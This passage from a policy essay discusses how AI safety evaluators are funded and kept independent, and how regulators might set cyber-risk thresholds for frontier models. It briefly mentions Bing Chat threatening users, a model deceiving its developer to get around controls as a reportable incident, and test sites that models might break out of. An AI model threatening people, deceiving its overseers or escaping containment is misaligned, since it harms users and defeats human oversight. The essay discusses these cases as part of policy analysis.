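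Philanthropists can quickly fund work that neither governments nor companies want done, and they need not have a financial interest in whether a model passes. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that donations have helped fill the funding gap so far, but consider them too small and unpredictable to support the field.

Unpredictable donations would do particular damage under a risk threshold. If a foundation paid for a survey of cybercrime losses one year and moved on to another cause the next, the evidence would go out of date, and some models might fail only because nobody had paid to update it. Donations are better suited to testing a new method that a public body can take over if it works. Donors also can't compel a company to let anyone examine a model.

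### When the developer pays its own evaluator

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the evaluator directly. The two sign a contract that covers access, timing and confidentiality, and testing can grow with the number of models without a change to any government budget. The June draft used this arrangement for audits, requiring each large developer to hire a licensed organization itself, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

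Koivula and Tlaie base their main objection on Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. This can happen without open corruption. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing which found that such incentives systematically push results in management's favor. Evaluators may also hold shares in a company they used to work for, or hope to work for one they are testing.

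Licensing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an evaluator has five clients who each pay $2 million a year. If it fails a client's model, it may lose that client's $2 million. If it passes a model that should have failed and the government finds out, it may lose its license and all $10 million. Counting only one year's income, the evaluator does better by being strict only if the chance of detection is above 20%.

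The regulator can change this calculation by repeating some of the tests itself, which raises the chance of detection. It can also require developers to change evaluators regularly, as Koivula and Tlaie recommend. An evaluator that will lose the client next year anyway has less to gain from pleasing it. But a new evaluator needs time to learn a company's models and safeguards, so changing too often would make the tests worse.

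AI companies can support research with cash or with credits for using their models. Britain is setting up a £100 million laboratory, separate from AISI, to detect biological threats with AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits. This creates no obvious conflict of interest, because the laboratory won't judge whether their models are safe. AISI's independence would be much more doubtful if it accepted credits worth more than its budget from companies whose models it tests, even if it set every test itself.

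### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

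OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This gives evaluators much better access than testing a finished model from outside. They can examine internal models before release and see how a company uses them, which matters for risks such as automated AI research. Companies can still limit what others learn by controlling publication, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. A regulator using such a report to apply a legal limit would need the full version, even if the public could not see it.

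The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because they work for a government agency with legal powers over the bank, while METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic chose to let in. A right to publish is less useful if the company can decline to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

Who pays the embedded evaluators is less clear than what they are allowed to see. If the host company paid their salaries, it would control both their income and their access, and an evaluator could lose both at once. Paying them from fees or a pooled fund would end their financial dependence on the company, but they would still depend on it for access unless they had a legal right to it.

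### What more money could not buy

CAISI's budget is small and more money would clearly help, but hiring is already difficult. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty."

The CAISI bill would allow higher salaries, up to the vice president's, for at most 15 specialists. The earlier draft did not cap the number of specialists. If Congress raised the budget to $100 million and kept the cap, CAISI would probably have to spend much of the increase on contractors, equipment and staff at ordinary government pay. A Senate bill that MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* described in early 2026 would also give the government more power to hire AI experts.

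Tours of duty would make recruitment easier but somewhat reduce independence. A researcher who comes from an AI company may still own shares in it and may want to go back. CAISI could require researchers to sell their shares and avoid working on their former employer's models, but few people are qualified, and each restriction would leave even fewer to choose from.

A shortage of secure test sites also limits evaluation research. Testing a model's ability to attack computer networks requires a site that the model can't break out of, and the Hugging Face breach showed that even OpenAI's own evaluations did not always meet that standard. Classified tests also need staff with security clearances and protected computers. The June draft would have had the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation create shared test sites, which would spare each evaluator the cost of building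 its own. Even with funding, these sites would take time to set up.

More funding helps least with access to models, because it doesn't give evaluators the right to examine a model without its developer's consent. The CAISI bill relies on voluntary agreements with developers and gives CAISI no regulatory power. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a far larger budget, but it also works through agreements with companies, including a recently expanded research partnership with Google DeepMind.

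The CAISI bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities on the basis of information the company gave CAISI. CAISI could publish that information only with the company's consent. These restrictions would probably make companies more willing to cooperate. But if CAISI learned from a developer's data that the developer's safeguards let through 5% of attackers, a regulator might be unable to use that finding to fail the model.

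Money is therefore the main constraint on better crime statistics and larger laboratory trials, which researchers could start as soon as someone paid for them. Audits of safeguards are the most likely to change whether a model is judged to be within a cyber risk limit, but they depend much more on what a developer is willing to show. Congress could increase CAISI's budget tenfold and still learn little about those safeguards unless it also gave CAISI the right to inspect them and let a regulator act on the findings.

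## Whether a threshold must wait for the research

Much of the research that a risk threshold needs has no committed funder, and some of it would take years. One response is that regulators should pay for it first and set the threshold afterward. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A threshold needs reliable estimates of risk.
2. Present estimates of AI risk are unreliable.
3. A badly set threshold does more harm than none.
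4. Regulators should therefore fund research now and leave the threshold for later.

Few people defend the whole argument, but parts of it have prominent supporters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. The investor Martin Casado wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, he said AI policy had to rest on empirical evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and that the bill could hurt American competitiveness.

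### Acting on capabilities first

Koessler and colleagues agree that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide which models a company may release, but they would still use risk thresholds now, mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and give them a larger role as estimates improved. Until then, a company whose model exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its regulator or run more tests, but exceeding the threshold wouldn't block the release by itself.

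Setting a capability threshold still requires risk estimates, because whoever sets it must have some idea of the harm that models above it could do. How good the estimates must be depends on what the rule demands. Suppose estimates of a model's annual harm run from $100 million to $10 billion. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and prevents a tenth of the harm is worth having anywhere in that range. A ban that costs $1 billion in lost benefits is worth it at the top of the range but not at the bottom. Poor estimates are therefore a reason to hold back from bans, which is roughly what Bommasani and his co-authors argued, but not a reason to postpone every threshold.

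### How unreliable the estimates are

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case against using AI risk probabilities in policy in their AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a theory of how AI and its governance will develop that would support a similar estimate. That leaves personal judgment, which differs enormously from person to person.

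In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The middle half of the experienced forecasters put it between almost zero and 1%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites individual researchers whose estimates range from effectively zero to 99%.

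Narayanan and Kapoor add that past accuracy can't show which forecasters to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Using the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better. The number is this high partly because the two predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than anyone could make carefully.

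These arguments about extinction are much weaker for cybercrime, which has a long record. Estimates of the global cost of cybercrime vary by a factor of ten, which is poor by an insurer's standards, but the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 100 or more. The unreliability of present estimates therefore can't justify the same timetable for both risks.

A lack of past disasters also doesn't show that the risk is low. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

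*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the same disaster to answer the objection that AI risk has no objective probabilities. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either. The paper argues that decision-makers have to work with rough probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that to restrict people legitimately, a government must be able to explain why without relying on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." If it forbids companies to publish open models, for instance, it burdens identifiable people to prevent a speculative harm. Mandatory testing wouldn't fully answer this objection, because hacking tests can't measure the probability of extinction.

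This is a good reason not to write an extinction probability into law. But a government that permits a release also exposes people to a risk, based on the contested belief that the risk is small. In a comment on the authors' newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander made the related point that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make the risk worse either. He was happy to support policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates. Compulsory testing fits that description better than a ban does.

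### What a bad threshold would cost

A limit that is too strict deprives people of useful models and gives developers a reason to move elsewhere. The regulator can correct this by approving the model later, but people will have missed its benefits in the meantime. A limit that is too lax lets dangerous models through. That is no worse than having no limit, unless people treat approval as proof of safety or the limit replaces stricter rules. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluations can create a false sense of security, and the original FRONTIER Act would have displaced state safety laws.

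A regulator can reverse a mistaken refusal, but if it mistakenly allows a release, it can't recall the weights people have downloaded. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger safety margin where the harm would be more serious and harder to reverse.

It would be worse to set a threshold that nobody can revise than to start with the wrong one. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the responsible official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the law from covering a growing number of harmless models as training runs get larger. But as algorithms improve and dangerous models take less compute to train, more of them would fall below the threshold.

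Even without a threshold, the government intervenes. After the June order that suspended access to Claude Fable 5, Sexton questioned whether OpenAI would have received the same treatment for GPT-5.5, which he considered similarly capable. Officials are still improvising. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A mediocre published threshold that officials can revise is probably better than improvisation, because developers can plan for it and challenge it.

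### Rules that produce the evidence

Waiting could also prevent regulators from getting the evidence they are waiting for. Casper and colleagues argue that companies have a reason not to record dangers, since an engineer's warning can later be used against them in court, and that lawyers advise them not to put such warnings in writing. Companies also choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. If the law required every developer to document and report such problems, companies would no longer benefit from staying ignorant of them.

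Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about how developers work from rules about what they may do. They list 15 aims that don't require agreement on which risks are real, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictions on what developers may do. Their argument is therefore convincing for compulsory testing and reporting, but not for introducing a pass-or-fail limit now.

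They also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that the article by Bommasani and others didn't disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. This is a reason to examine the article closely, but doesn't make its argument wrong. The article called for evaluations and incident reporting, though it didn't say what part regulators should play in them.

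The amount of evidence from incident reports depends on what counts as an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Such near misses should be more common than catastrophes, so analysts could estimate their frequency sooner. A hundred reports in a year would let them estimate the true rate to within about 20%.

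But writing the definitions can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident under a cybersecurity law Congress passed in 2022.

Some evidence also gets harder to collect as models improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behavior is becoming harder to explain. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that collecting empirical evidence about extinction usually requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if the risk is real. If companies keep building while regulators do research, the public is exposed to that risk.

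### Who has to prove what

A threshold also needs a rule for cases in which the evidence is inconclusive. Some proposals would make developers show that a model is safe. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes Jayapal's framework, under which testing in isolated government facilities would have to show that high-risk systems are safe. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.

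Other proposals make the government show that a model is dangerous. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that under the original FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an emergency order if the developer asked for a hearing. A draft bill from Anthropic would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by persuading a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A deadline can have a similar effect. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI that would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

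| Proposal | Who has to act or make the case | Result if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Thiergart's rule for high-risk systems | Developer | Development stops |
| Jayapal's framework | Developer | No release |
| MONITOR Act | Developer | No release |
| CAISI testing with a deadline | CAISI | Release goes ahead |
| Original FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Commerce Secretary | No restriction |
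| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | No restriction |

Who has the burden of proof, and how high the standard is, can matter more than the limit itself. In the earlier example of a $1 billion limit, analysts with poor evidence thought there was a 31% chance that a model's true harm was above the limit. If the government had to show that the harm was more likely than not to exceed the limit, the developer could release the model. If the developer had to be 95% sure that the harm was below the limit, it could not release the model on the same evidence.

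Developers are better placed to produce the evidence, since they have the model, the usage data and the money. If they bore the burden of proof, they would also have a reason to pay for research that nobody now has to fund. But if no amount of research could provide the proof, as Barnett and Thiergart believe is true of autonomous AI at present, the rule would amount to a ban that no legislature had openly voted for. Or a regulator under commercial pressure might start accepting weak proof, and the threshold would then have little effect.

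A more workable rule would require stronger evidence of safety where a mistake is harder to undo. A developer might need only tested safeguards and close monitoring to offer a model to vetted users, but much stronger evidence to publish its weights. If no developer could meet the higher standard, developers would keep the weights on their own servers and could continue working on their models. The rule would offer less protection from internal models, which could be dangerous before any release.

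### The incentive to estimate low

As Koessler and colleagues warn, a binding limit gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. The company wouldn't need to falsify anything. If a risk model multiplies five probabilities and the company chooses a value 20% too low for each, the total falls by two-thirds:

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Each choice could look reasonable by itself, especially where experts already disagree by much more than 20%.

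Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, having different outside assessors estimate each step. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily tell how low the estimate must be for the model to pass, and one biased assessor can do only limited damage. This wouldn't help if the developer chose all the assessors or supplied all their information.

A developer's choice among honest assessors can also distort the result. Suppose five organizations estimate a model's risk independently, and nine in ten estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth. The lowest of the five will typically be a little under half the true figure. A developer that learned which organization tended to give low estimates could hire it and get much of this reduction without anyone acting improperly. The regulator could prevent this by assigning the assessor or using the median of several estimates.

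Independent estimates need information from both companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defenses. Without both, an outside assessor would have to guess at part of the estimate. A company can also influence the result through the information it supplies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture," in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

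The regulator could also specify the method, including the tests, the token budget and the way to combine expert estimates. Companies would then have fewer choices to exploit, and results would be comparable. But developers could train their models for a known test, and the test might soon be too easy. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the government license organizations to assess developers. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into law. Fathom, which also supports the bill, likes that competing organizations could improve their methods and that the government could revoke the license of one whose work proved unreliable.

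Revocation punishes a lenient assessor only after its mistake is discovered, which may be too late for a rare catastrophe. It seems better to keep fixed the parts of the method that a company could manipulate, such as who chooses the assessor and which percentile counts as the upper estimate, and to let the regulator replace the test tasks often and keep them secret.

### A provisional rule

A rule for hacking ability could start with a capability threshold and specify when a risk threshold would replace it. It might use the following numbers.

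Each new frontier model would get 50 attempts to take over a simulated company network that the government keeps secret. Seven complete takeovers would trigger the extra duties, as in the earlier example with a 5% reference rate. At about $230 per attempt, the computing would cost about $11,500 per model.

A model that reached the trigger would need an independent audit of its safeguards before public release. The auditor would estimate attackers' exposure to the model as a share of what it would be under public access. The provisional cutoffs could be the maximum levels calculated earlier for a $1 billion limit, which were 7.4% with the lowest estimate of cybercrime and 0.7% with the highest. The regulator would block a public release above 7.4% and allow one below 0.7%. Between those levels, the developer could release the model but would have to report incidents and make every reasonably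 practicable improvement.

This would keep a release from depending on which estimate of cybercrime is right, but it would still rely on the calculation's other assumptions. The regulator would therefore need to adjust the limits as audits and incident reports came in. Downloadable weights would always exceed the upper limit, so they would need a separate rule, such as a trial period online.

The regulator would review the test every six months and the whole rule after two years, and could tighten or loosen both. A risk threshold would replace the capability threshold once three conditions were met:

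- The legislature has set a limit on annual harm.
- Two independent teams have estimated the added harm from each of three successive models, and their estimates for each model agree to within a factor of three.
- At least 16 of 20 published predictions, for example about the number of ransomware attacks in the next quarter, have fallen within the analysts' 90% ranges.

If the predictions were independent, analysts whose ranges were as good as they claimed would pass the last test about 96% of the time, while those whose ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time would pass about 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to track records is much weaker here because predictions about cybercrime can be checked against new results every few months. There would be no comparable predictions to check for extinction or a major biological attack, so those risks might remain governed by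 capability thresholds indefinitely.

Provisional rules can easily become permanent, as aviation's limit of one in a billion did. If the rule expired automatically, companies that disliked it would gain by delaying the research. If it stayed in force until the conditions were met, companies that thought it too strict would have a reason to help pay for better evidence. The regulator might have little reason to hurry, so the law should require it to publish its progress on each condition at every review.

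### The closest current proposals

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the clearest timetable. Congress would receive a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI supports the bill but regrets that developers would have to disclose information about their systems only before deployment, not before training or internal use. The bill provides for gathering evidence and sets a date for using it, but has no capability threshold to apply in the meantime.

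An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), would have had the Commerce Secretary review the definition of a covered model at least every two years and recommend any needed changes, based on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. These reviews would have prepared a move toward capability thresholds, but not a further move to a risk threshold.

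The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, comes closest in substance. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve. The safety standards could include capability thresholds like the one above. By contrast, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

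Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could halt a model without a published standard for when to do so.
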